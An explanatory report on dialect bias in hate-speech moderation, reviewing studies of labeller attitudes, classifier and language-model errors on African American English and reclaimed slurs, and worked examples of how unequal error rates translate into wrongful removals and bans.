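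In a 2019 study, Sap and colleagues tested whether knowing more about the speaker affects how labellers rate tweets. They took 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta collections, with a mix of dialects and original labels, and had three separate groups of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, rate them. Each group gave every tweet five ratings. The first group received ordinary instructions. The second was also told the tweet's likely dialect, according to Blodgett's model, and that dialect can be a clue to the author's race. The third was asked to think about the author's likely race. All the workers answered whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone, and the researchers scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

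When workers rated whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, the mean rating was 0.55 with ordinary instructions and 0.44 with either dialect or race information. The share of plain "yes" answers fell from 42.5% to 33.1% with dialect information and 30.1% with race information. When workers rated whether the tweets offended them personally, the mean fell from 0.33 to 0.25 with race information, while dialect information made no significant difference.

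The experiment shows that a label depends partly on what the labeller knows about the speaker. It doesn't show which rating was right, because some of the tweets probably were abusive, so the correct mean was probably above zero. The workers may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, and Sap and colleagues point out that people don't like to seem prejudiced. Three quarters of the workers were white, so the results are weak evidence of how African American labellers would have responded. Garg and colleagues note that information about the speaker can also trigger a labeller's prejudices and lead to harsher labels.

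### The labellers' attitudes

Ignorance of the dialect may explain part of the problem, and hostility might explain more. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, of which five contained swear words, five were in African American English without swear words, and five were racist towards Black people. The participants also answered questions from the Modern Racism Scale, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

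The higher people scored on the racism scale, the less racist they found the racist posts, with a correlation of -0.57. For the posts in African American English, the correlation between the score and calling them racist was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ratings, and the score had no significant link with how offensive people found them. Black and white participants didn't differ significantly on these posts either, which surprised the researchers, but with only about 83 Black participants the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

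In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and this time the posts in African American English could contain swear words and slurs. Conservatives rated these posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The difference was much larger for posts with the -a form of the n-word, which conservatives were more likely to call racist. The link between racist beliefs and finding the dialect offensive fell just short of statistical significance.

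The paper's abstract gives the two results about racist beliefs in one sentence, but the evidence for one is much stronger than for the other. Labellers with racist views will miss a good deal of abuse aimed at Black people. But these labellers probably account for little of the excess flagging of African American English, which seems to come from more ordinary reactions to swearing and reclaimed slurs. Labellers' views matter for other kinds of abuse too. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023), 109 workers' political leanings and sexist attitudes affected how often they agreed with experts about sexist tweets.

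### Eight posts and a word count

A small invented example shows how training can go wrong. Suppose a team has collected and labeled eight posts, and two of the labels are wrong. In these posts, "finna" means "about to".

| | Post | Label | Is the label right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | she finna win this damn game | Abusive | No |
| 2 | we finna eat damn good | Abusive | No |
| 3 | finna beat you ugly idiot | Abusive | Yes |
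| 4 | finna call my mom | Harmless | Yes |
| 5 | you ugly idiot | Abusive | Yes |
| 6 | about to call my mom | Harmless | Yes |
| 7 | about to eat | Harmless | Yes |
| 8 | about to win this game | Harmless | Yes |

Each word's weight is the number of abusive posts containing it minus the number of harmless posts containing it. "Finna" is in three abusive posts and one harmless one, so its weight is +2. "Idiot" also gets +2. "About" and "to" each get -3, and "eat" gets 0 because it is in one abusive post and one harmless one. Words that the model wasn't trained on also get 0. To score a post, the model adds up the weights of its words, and it flags the post if the total is above zero.

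The model's output matches the label on all eight training posts. But it flags the new post "finna eat", which scores 2 + 0 = 2, and clears "about to eat", which means the same and scores -6. It also clears "about to beat you", a threat, because the -6 for "about to" outweighs the +1 for "beat" and the +2 for "you". Three of the four training posts with "finna" had an abusive label, but the model will flag every post that combines "finna" only with words that aren't in the training posts.

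With the correct labels on posts 1 and 2, "finna" would have a weight of -2 and the model would clear "finna eat". But correct labels aren't always enough. If the team's search had found post 3 and missed the other three "finna" posts, "finna" would have a weight of +1 and the model would flag "finna cook", even though every label was right.

Real classifiers are more complicated, but the ones that Davidson and colleagues trained in 2019 also gave weights to words and short phrases. Newer models take the surrounding words into account, but they too learn by matching labels. In the 2017 Davidson collection, Sap and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between the probability that a tweet was in African American English and the offensive label. In the Founta collection, the correlation with the abusive label was 0.35. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech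 Detection*, looked at the test tweets that Blodgett's model identified as African American English. They found that 97% of those in the Davidson collection had a hateful or offensive label, and 71% of those in the Founta collection had a toxic label.

So a classifier that flagged every tweet in the dialect would match the Davidson labels 97% of the time, and training would do little to make it draw finer distinctions. The remaining 3% came to only 49 tweets in Xia's test set, so the 46.3% in the last section was probably also calculated from very few tweets.

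Xia and colleagues argue that classifiers make the labellers' bias worse, because the labellers were probably too harsh on the dialect already and the classifiers also flag tweets that the labellers had cleared. This is plausible, and the toy model does the same to new posts. But any imperfect classifier will flag some cleared tweets. To show that a classifier makes the bias worse overall, researchers would have to find that it flags a larger share of tweets in the dialect than the labellers did. In the Davidson collection the labellers had already flagged 97% of them, so a classifier could hardly flag a larger share.

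### "I am a gay man"

Classifiers make the same kind of mistake with words for groups of people. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes work at Jigsaw on a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the test data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data were similar, more than half the comments containing "gay" were toxic, so a classifier that treated the word itself as a warning sign would have been right more often than not.

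"Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as overall, whereas "black" and "white" were only slightly more common and "heterosexual" was slightly less common. The classifier's error therefore depended on how people on those pages had used each word. The error didn't require a keyword search or mistaken labels, because editors who wrote "gay" often meant it as an insult and too few others used it differently. Length may have added to the problem, since toxic comments tended to be short and "I am a gay man" is also short.

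To test this explanation, the team added 4,620 harmless passages containing the affected words to the training data. The classifier did better on test sentences about identity, while adding the same number of random passages didn't help, so the cause was the lack of harmless examples, at least in this case. In 2017, Davidson and colleagues reported similar errors on Twitter. Their classifier wrongly flagged a tweet by a gay man who was delighted that an openly queer actor had a leading role.

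### Swear words or grammar?

African American English differs from white-aligned English in both vocabulary and grammar. *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (2022) examines which of these sets off abuse classifiers. Harris, Halevy and colleagues trained two versions of BERT, one on the Davidson collection and one on the Founta collection, and ran both on 50,000 tweets that Blodgett's model rated at least 90% likely to be in the dialect. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 of these tweets with milder words of similar meaning and ran the classifiers again.

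| Training data | Label | All 50,000 tweets | Tweets with swear words | Same tweets, swear words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson collection | Offensive | 28.5% | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| | Hate speech | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta collection | Abusive | 19.9% | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| | Hate speech | 5.4% | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Replacing the swear words removed most of the hate speech labels from the Founta-trained classifier and a third of the offensive labels from the other. But each classifier still gave more than half of the reworded tweets a bad label, about twice the rate for all 50,000 tweets. Imperfect rewording may explain some of this, since only 78% of the 50 tweets checked had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the experiment and confirmed that swear words affect the result,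 but found that the size of the effect depends on how the replacements are chosen.

To test the effect of grammar, Harris and colleagues listed typical words and phrases in four categories, such as "finna", "she be", "she done" and "don't never". Tweets containing them got labels such as "offensive" about as often as the rest. For example, the Davidson-trained classifier labelled 27.9% of the tweets with habitual "be" and similar forms offensive, against 28.5% of all tweets. They concluded that these features have little effect.

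The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. All 50,000 tweets were very likely to be in African American English, so the results show only that tweets with "she be" fare no worse than other tweets in the dialect. They don't show how either group would fare against the same sentences in white-aligned English, a comparison the researchers leave to future work. For the same reason, the study can't show how much of the gap between the dialects comes from swearing. The two words discussed in the last section explain at most about a quarter of the gap, but there are many other swear words.

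Vocabulary and grammar are also hard to separate. In "I saw his ass yesterday", from the last section, "his ass" works as a pronoun. In an example from Harris and colleagues, the Davidson-trained classifier labelled a tweet beginning "ain't none wrong with yo ass" as hate speech, but labelled it normal once "butt" replaced "ass". The Founta-trained classifier labelled both versions abusive. If speakers of the dialect are told to avoid swearing so that they aren't flagged, some of them are being asked to change their grammar.

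### Would experts label better?

*Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016) is the usual source for the claim that experts make better labellers. Crowd workers and feminist and anti-racist activists labelled the same 6,909 tweets. By majority vote, the crowd workers marked 5.8% of the tweets as racist and 19.0% as sexist, while the activists marked 1.4% and 13.1%. When all the crowd workers agreed, their labels were much closer to the activists'. Classifiers trained on the activists' labels also performed better, but Waseem tested each classifier against labels from its own group, so the activists' labels were easier to predict but may not have been more accurate.

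Fewer abusive labels should lead to fewer false positives, but the gap between dialects may remain. The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on the activists' labels flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones. They took this as a sign that activists may have the same biases as everyone else. However, the rates were low and the tweets came from the Waseem and Hovy keyword search, so the sampling may have caused the gap. Davidson's team used only the activists' labels, but both groups labelled the same tweets, so a fairer test would be to train a classifier on each set of labels and compare how the two treat the dialect.

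People can also be experts on racism and sexism without knowing African American English. Waseem treated the activists as a single group to protect their privacy, so readers can't tell whether any of them spoke the dialect. Speakers might also disagree with one another. Sap and colleagues recommend including speakers as labellers in future projects, but note that Black Americans vary in how they see the dialect.

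Researchers also disagree about what a correct label would be. Zeerak Waseem and others argue that labellers should never mark the -a form of the n-word as offensive, because so many speakers of African American English use it every day. Davidson and colleagues accept that nobody should penalise African Americans for using the word, but ask what a platform should do when a white user directs it at a Black user. Better labellers could settle many of the easier cases, but labellers who see only the text will have to give both uses the same label.

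## Do the language models now used for moderation make the same error?

Language models make the same error, though some make it much less often than others. When a researcher rewrote messages into African American English without changing their meaning, 18 of 19 language models labeled the rewritten versions toxic more often than the originals. In another test, one guard model flagged every post in which people from the targeted community thought the slur was reclaimed. Larger models do better on some tests. Most published results are for models well behind the best available at the end of 2026, so they are weak evidence about the strongest systems a platform could use now.

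### How a language model judges a post

To moderate with a general-purpose language model, a platform puts its written policy in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. For the caption "She be killing it every damn time, I'm dead", the prompt might contain a page on what counts as harassment, followed by the caption and an instruction to answer "violation" or "no violation" and give a reason.

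Some guard models return much less than that. According to Chance and Chang, WildGuard's developers sorted its training data into 13 kinds of harm, but the model returns only three yes-or-no answers that don't name the harm. ShieldGemma's score comes from the weights the model gives to "yes" and "no" as possible answers. If "yes" gets four times the weight of "no", the score is 0.8.

One reason to expect fewer errors from these systems is that language models learn from far more text than the 2019 classifiers did, including some ordinary conversation in African American English. However, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites an estimate that the dialect makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because developers' quality and toxicity filters remove it more often. Still, 0.007% of a billion documents is 70,000, nearly three times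 the number of tweets in the Davidson collection.

The second reason is that a platform can write an exception into the policy, such as allowing friendly use of a slur within the group it targets. This helps only if the model can tell which uses are friendly.

### Nine systems and three reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang used the 300 posts described in the first section to test four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3) and Perspective. By majority vote, the annotators considered the slur reclaimed in about 59% of the posts.

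A program that always answered "reclaimed" would therefore be right 59% of the time. To allow for this, Chance and Chang also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model calls half the posts reclaimed and matches the annotators on 60% of all posts. Assigning those labels at random would match the annotators on 0.59 × 0.5 + 0.41 × 0.5, or 50%. Kappa is then (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.2. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, while agreement no better than chance gives 0, as does flagging every post.

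Across all 300 posts, the systems' kappa ranged from -0.10 to 0.30. Kappa was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3, reached only 0.04. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat the 59% accuracy of always answering "reclaimed", and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

WildGuard flagged all the reclaimed posts and nearly all the derogatory ones. Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates. It nearly always put them in its "hate" category, although that category's definition doesn't cover friendly use. Perspective ranked near the bottom, so most of the newer systems did at least somewhat better than the tool they are replacing.

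Systems built for moderation did no better as a group than general-purpose models. ShieldGemma beat Gemma 2, the model it is based on, but WildGuard had the lowest accuracy of all. Whether a reclaimed post stays up may therefore depend mostly on which supplier the platform chose. PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies, new study reveals* describes another comparison, in which seven systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also treated the same content differently.

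### How far to trust the annotators

The low kappas are not entirely evidence of model error, because the annotators also disagreed with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, who built the collection, recruited 21 annotators through networks for Black, queer and women AI researchers (*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, 2026). The annotators' Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. Interviews with seven of the annotators suggested that family and personal history explained some of the disagreement.

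The models' agreement with the annotators follows the same order, highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word. If the annotators can barely agree on the right label, even an excellent classifier will have a kappa close to zero. So the finding that these models do worst on language reclaimed by Black speakers may be partly, or even largely, a result of noisy labels. With 100 posts for each slur, chance can also move kappa by about 0.2 in either direction. WildGuard's result doesn't have this problem, because a system that flags every post is wrong about the reclaimed ones, whichever they are.

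The annotators and the models were also given different questions. The annotators had to suppose that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt told the models nothing about the author, so a model's "derogatory" label for an ambiguous post may have been sensible given the prompt. The guard models weren't asked about reclamation. Chance and Chang counted a verdict of "unsafe" or "harmful request" as "derogatory", although WildGuard's developers designed it to judge what people ask chatbots, and a post can break a rule for reasons unrelated to the slur.

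The posts are also harder than a random sample would be. Chance and colleagues chose them from texts that Detoxify had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic, and 141 of the 300 come from DynaHate, whose contributors wrote entries to fool a classifier. The results show that these systems can't reliably read reclaimed slurs, but they don't show how often the systems would make mistakes on a real platform.

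### Adding definitions to the prompt

Chance and Chang then tried a second prompt that defined reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or in-group identity, defined derogatory use as disparaging, and told the model to assume the author belonged to the community. For ShieldGemma, they added a statement to its hate speech policy that reclaimed language isn't a violation. They couldn't do this for WildGuard or Llama Guard 3, whose answers don't vary with the prompt.

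The change helped GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for the reclaimed posts, rose by 0.11 to 0.27. Llama 3 and WildChat got worse, because more than half of the labels they changed had been correct. The new prompt supplied both the definitions and the author's identity, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

ShieldGemma's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but mainly because it gave lower scores to reclaimed and derogatory posts alike. The average probability it assigned to a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For posts with the n-word, the two drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. A reclaimed post that had scored 0.60 would typically drop to 0.47, below the 0.5 threshold, but some of the abuse would also drop below it, much as if the threshold had been raised.

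The models that explain their decisions also began repeating words from the prompt. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the second prompt, became the most characteristic word in their reasons for calling uses of the n-word *derogatory*. Words from the definitions appeared in the reasons for both verdicts, so a moderator reviewing an appeal can't take such a reason as evidence that the model weighed the context. Chance and Chang tried only one set of definitions and note that examples from the community or further training might work better.

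### The same message in two dialects

Slurs are a small part of African American English, and a better test of dialect bias would keep the message the same and change only the grammar. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) rewrote 20 short messages expressing confrontation or frustration, using nine features of the dialect, including habitual "be", a dropped "is", double negatives and "gon'" for the future. Between January and March 2026, 19 models from nine organisations classified the messages as toxic or not. The models included GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which seem to be among the newest with published results on this question.

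On average, the models called the dialect versions toxic 9.1 percentage points more often, and 18 of the 19 called them toxic more often. All 19 were more likely to say that the dialect versions expressed anger, by 15.3 points on average. Harris and colleagues left this comparison to future work in their study of swearing and grammar. The results suggest that grammar matters, at least for language models.

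The evidence is thin, though. The messages were confrontational, so some may have deserved the label in either dialect, and the 9.1-point gap is in flagging, not in false positives. Twenty constructed pairs can't represent how people write online, and the models received only a question about toxicity, not a platform's policy.

Törnberg also ran a test with names instead of dialect. When a short text introduced someone with a name common among Black Americans, all 19 models were slightly more likely to call the person hireable than when the name was common among white Americans. When the text was in African American English, all 19 were less likely to do so, by 30.5 points on average. Törnberg attributes this to developers training models not to discriminate by name, which is easy for an auditor to check, and paying less attention to dialect. Developers who test for racial bias only with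 names might therefore miss that a model penalises the way many Black people write.

Haq and Saldías found nearly the opposite in chatbots. They gave two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, more than 2,000 prompts on gender, race, religion and politics. When the user's instruction was in African American English or Singaporean English, the models almost never refused to answer. When the user wrote in standard English but said he was Black, they refused more often. A chatbot's refusal isn't a moderation decision, and the dialect appeared only in a short instruction that pressed for a quick answer. But the experiment shows that a dialect doesn't always make a safety system stricter.

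### Dialect or merely unfamiliar text?

If a filter flags dialect just because it has seen little text like it, misspelled standard English should cause the same errors. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested this on filters that screen prompts for image generators. They had GPT-5.4 translate 2,400 harmless picture descriptions and 2,216 harmful prompts into five varieties of English.

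For comparison, they added random typos to the original prompts until CLIP, a model that represents the meaning of text as a list of numbers, placed each misspelled prompt as far from the original as the dialect version was. The table gives the results for African American English. NSFW-T is a small classifier from 2022, and LatentGuard compares each prompt with a set of harmful concepts.

| Filter | Prompts | Standard English | With typos | African American English |
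|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | Harmless, flagged | 15.6% | 15.6% | 32.4% |
| | Harmful, flagged | 71.6% | 67.9% | 88.1% |
| LatentGuard | Harmless, flagged | 3.8% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| | Harmful, flagged | 37.3% | 33.6% | 52.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Harmless, flagged | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| | Harmful, flagged | 30.0% | 28.9% | 26.9% |

NSFW-T flagged twice as many harmless prompts in African American English as in standard English. Typos made no difference, so unfamiliar spelling can't explain the gap. Unfamiliar spelling probably does explain most of the increase in harmless prompts flagged by LatentGuard, because typos alone raised its rate from 3.8% to 6.9%.

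OpenAI's service, the only one of the three that platforms commonly use to moderate posts, had no such problem. It flagged about five of the 2,400 harmless prompts in standard English and about two in African American English. But it missed more harmful prompts in African American English than in standard English, an example of under-protection. The harmless prompts were also an easy test, since few filters would mistake a description of an unmade bed for abuse. Joking insults between friends are much harder to judge, and Chance and Chang found that OpenAI's Omni-Moderation often gave high hate and harassment scores to reclaimed slurs.

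The results for other varieties of English were mixed. NSFW-T flagged 43.8% of the harmless prompts in Chicano English, but it flagged about as many in Indian English as in standard English, and fewer in Jamaican English.

The study's weak point is the translation. Kim and colleagues had a second model translate the prompts back and found that the meaning had hardly changed, but no native speakers checked the translations. In one example, a skateboarder's "dynamic jump trick" became "a sick jump trick and stuff", and NSFW-T's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. The filter may have reacted to slang that the translator added, and the comparison with typos can't rule that out.

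The team also retrained the model underlying NSFW-T on their own data. When they used only standard English prompts, its false positive rate on the dialects differed from its rate on standard English by 11.5 points on average. When they used equal numbers of prompts from all six varieties, the difference disappeared. This fits the earlier evidence that gaps in the training data are enough to cause the bias, but an easy test on machine-made prompts is weak evidence of how well balanced training data would work on real posts.

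### Newer guard models in eleven languages

The guard models that Chance and Chang tested date from 2024. Sabadin and colleagues tested three from 2025: two sizes of Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and PolyGuard, trained on 17 languages. They also tested a multilingual word list and a conventional toxicity classifier.

The researchers used sentences from HateCheck and its ten-language sequel. Some were harmless but resembled hate, such as those that quote an insult to condemn it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs or swear words. The main measure is the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen hateful sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the word list, which gives no scores, and for the native speakers who had labelled the sentences, they averaged the share of hateful sentences and the share of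 harmless sentences classified correctly.

| System | Harmless flagged, English | Hateful missed, English | Ranking, English | Ranking, Arabic | Ranking, Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
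| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers | | | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The systems did reliably worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where native speakers had called 55% of the harmless sentences hateful, so the human standard was low.

The larger models are much better, however. Across nine of the languages, the average ranking score rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the larger one, which also wrongly flagged far fewer harmless sentences. The small model still flagged 52% of the harmless English sentences with reclaimed slurs, though the four classifiers in the original HateCheck study flagged between 60% and 82%.

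PolyGuard ranked the English sentences best, yet it flagged more harmless ones than the word list did. Because it ranks these sentences well, a platform could reduce the false positives by raising the threshold and giving up some of its very high detection rate. Raising the threshold can't help much in Arabic or in Hindi written in Latin letters, where even the larger models ranked the sentences little better than chance.

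Low false positive rates can also be misleading. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged 19.9% of the harmless Hindi sentences, its lowest rate in any language, but it missed 77.1% of the hateful ones. Someone who counted only false positives would conclude that the model treated Hindi speakers best.

The paper's three authors all have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations. They argue that moderation should look at what a message does instead of the words it contains, but they didn't test that approach. They published their code and the systems' individual decisions, so others can check the error rates without relying on that argument.

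The guard models were also tested outside their intended use, which was to judge requests to chatbots. But HateCheck has been public since 2021, and some of it may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate their scores. The study covers no dialects of English, so it can't show whether the larger models' gains extend to African American English.

### Language models as labellers

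Platforms and researchers also use language models to label the training data for smaller, cheaper classifiers. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven hate speech datasets, trained classifiers on the labels, and tested the classifiers on tweets in African American English and standard English. The classifiers gave labels such as "hate" or "offensive" to the African American English tweets more often, and had a higher false positive rate for them.

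Okpala and Cheng also tried mentioning the dialect in the prompt. When Sap and colleagues told crowd workers a tweet's likely dialect, the workers became less likely to say that it could offend someone, but the same information led the language models to put more of the African American English tweets in the abusive categories. These models are old, and newer ones may respond differently. But a platform that replaces its crowd workers with a language model can't assume that this will remove the bias from its training data, or that telling the model the author's dialect will help.

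## How do unequal error rates become unequal removals and bans?

A gap between two groups' error rates on a test set can lead to a larger or smaller gap in wrongful removals and bans, depending on how rare abuse is, where the platform sets its threshold, how many strikes lead to a ban, and who gets wrong decisions reversed. Platforms publish few of these numbers, and almost none broken down by user group. The worked examples in this section therefore use invented figures to show how the mechanism works, not to estimate any real platform's errors.

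### When abuse is rare

Suppose people who write in a minority dialect make a million posts in total, and other users also make a million. In both groups, 1% of the posts are abusive, and the classifier catches 80% of those. It wrongly flags 2% of the dialect writers' harmless posts and 1% of other users'.

| | Dialect writers | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts flagged | 8,000 | 8,000 |
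| Harmless posts flagged | 19,800 | 9,900 |
| Precision | 29% | 45% |

Each group writes 99 harmless posts for every abusive one, so even with error rates of 1% and 2%, the classifier flags more harmless posts than abusive ones in both groups. If the platform removed every flagged post, most removals would be mistakes, and dialect writers would lose 9,900 more harmless posts than other users.

The platform could raise the threshold. The next table is based on the assumptions that scores in each group follow a bell curve and that harmless posts in the dialect tend to score slightly higher than other harmless posts.

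| Threshold | Abuse caught in each group | Harmless posts flagged, dialect writers | Harmless posts flagged, other users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 88% | 41,600 | 22,500 | 1.8 |
| As above | 80% | 19,800 | 9,900 | 2.0 |
| Higher | 57% | 3,160 | 1,340 | 2.4 |

Raising the threshold from the middle row to the bottom one spares 16,640 harmless posts by dialect writers and 8,560 by other users. Dialect writers gain more, but the ratio of their risk to that of other users rises from 2.0 to 2.4. The ratio might not rise if scores were distributed differently, but a higher threshold doesn't by itself make the errors equal.

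Making a classifier less sensitive also leaves 4,300 of every 10,000 abusive posts online instead of 2,000. This often harms members of the same minorities. In *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), participants judged identical comments, and the predicted probability of asking for removal was 0.39 for Asian participants, 0.35 for Black participants and 0.33 for Hispanic participants. Women asked for removal more often than men, and lesbian, gay and bisexual participants slightly more often than others (0.33 against 0.31). Sabadin and colleagues warn that making a system less sensitive in order to spare speakers of a dialect also reduces those speakers' protection.

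### Three strikes

A user loses a post to one wrong removal but can lose the account after several. Suppose a user writes 200 harmless posts a year, the platform wrongly records a strike for 0.2% of harmless posts, and three strikes in a year close the account. This error rate is lower than those above because a platform that gave a strike for 1% of harmless posts would ban about a third of such users every year.

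At an error rate of 0.2%, the user can expect 0.4 wrong strikes a year and has about a 0.8% chance of getting three or more. At 0.4%, that chance is about 4.7%. Doubling the error rate makes a wrongful ban about six times as likely because a ban takes three separate mistakes, and each has become more likely. When errors are very rare, doubling the rate makes three of them almost eight times as likely (2 × 2 × 2).

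The number of strikes changes the picture considerably:

| Strikes that close the account | Chance of a wrongful ban at 0.2% | At 0.4% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 55% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 6.1% | 19% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 4.7% | 6.0 |
| 5 | 0.006% | 0.14% | 23 |

A more lenient ban rule reduces wrongful bans for everyone, and the group with more errors benefits most in absolute terms. But that group also receives a growing share of the wrongful bans that remain. A study of removed posts alone would find a ratio of 2 and badly underestimate the inequality in bans.

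Meta has made its strike rule more lenient. According to the *2024 Annual Report* (2025) of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, users can avoid a strike for their first violation of some rules by completing an educational exercise. Over three months from January 2025, more than 7.8 million Facebook and Instagram users opened the notice offering this. Nearly 3 million started the exercise, and more than 80% of those finished it. In the example above, forgiving one error means that a ban takes four errors. This lowers the chance of a ban to 0.08% for the user with the lower error rate and to 0.9% for the other, but raises the ratio between them to about 12. Because the notice lets users either appeal or do the exercise, people whose posts broke no rule may choose the exercise just to avoid a strike.

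There is some evidence that inequality is larger for account removals than for post removals. For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 social media users whether they had lost posts or accounts in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Among Black participants, 16% reported losing an account, compared with 10% of white participants. After adjusting for age, gender, politics and other characteristics, the odds of losing an account were 2.5 times as high for Black participants as for white ones. The odds of losing a post were 1.4 times as high, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Transgender and conservative participants also had higher odds ratios for accounts than for posts.

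Accumulating strikes would produce this pattern, but the survey can't show that they caused it. The uncertainty ranges for posts and accounts overlap, the researchers couldn't check what participants told them, and some participants had lost accounts over suspected spam, hacking or real-name rules.

### Errors that fall on the same people

Classifiers repeat their mistakes, whereas the calculation so far treats mistakes as random. A classifier that wrongly flags a particular greeting will flag it every time, so a person who uses it daily collects strikes much faster than a person who never does.

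Suppose the average error rate among 1,000 dialect writers is still 0.2%, but 100 of them use a reclaimed slur as an everyday word for a friend. The error rate is 1.1% for their posts and 0.1% for posts by the other 900. In a year, about 38 of the 100 would lose their accounts, along with about one of the other 900. The platform would wrongly ban about 39 of the 1,000 people, compared with eight if the same number of errors were spread evenly.

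Two groups can therefore have the same average error rate and very different numbers of wrongful bans. An audit of posts can't detect this unless it also records who wrote them. For the same reason, the average error rate for speakers of African American English could understate the risk for those who use the most distinctive words and overstate it for those who seldom write in the dialect.

### Fewer mistakes overall, more for a few

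Platforms usually judge a new system by its total number of mistakes, as in the claim that Meta's newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers. The total can fall even when results for a minority get worse. The table uses a million harmless posts, 5% of them by dialect writers.

| | Harmless posts | Wrongly removed, old system | Wrongly removed, new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other users | 950,000 | 9,500 (1.0%) | 7,600 (0.8%) |
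| Dialect writers | 50,000 | 1,000 (2.0%) | 1,500 (3.0%) |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,500 | 9,100 |

A new system could make 13% fewer mistakes in total but 50% more on dialect writers' posts. The published claim doesn't rule this out or show that it has happened, and the new systems might instead have improved most for minorities. An overall figure can't distinguish the two possibilities when 95% of the posts come from other people.

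Accuracy can be misleading even when researchers report it separately for each group. The classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on the Founta collection had similar accuracy on tweets in African American English (81.4%) and white-aligned tweets (82.7%), but it wrongly labelled tweets in the dialect abusive nearly six times as often. Accuracy counts false positives and false negatives equally, although a false positive removes an innocent person's post and a false negative leaves an abusive post up.

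Reporting error rates for every group solves this problem, but small samples produce gaps by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had a true error rate of 10% for each of ten language varieties, and the test included 100 posts in each, the highest and lowest measured rates would still differ by 9.2 points on average. With 400 posts each, they would differ by 4.6 points. Errors as rare as those in the strike example require much larger samples. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.2% and 0.4% requires nearly 12,000 harmless posts from each group, all read by people who know the dialect. Few researchers outside the platforms could pay for that, though a platform could.

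### Who gets a wrong decision reversed

Appeals could in principle undo the inequality, but not if both groups appeal and win equally often. If the platform removed all of the 19,800 harmless posts by dialect writers and the 9,900 by other users, such appeals would reduce the number of wrongful removals, but dialect writers would still have twice as many.

If access to appeals is unequal, the gap widens. Suppose that other users appeal 20% of their wrongful removals and win 60% of those appeals, while dialect writers appeal 10% and win 40%. Other users end up with about 8,700 posts wrongly removed, and dialect writers with about 19,000, 2.2 times as many. To end up with the same number, dialect writers would have to win back 56% of their wrongly removed posts.

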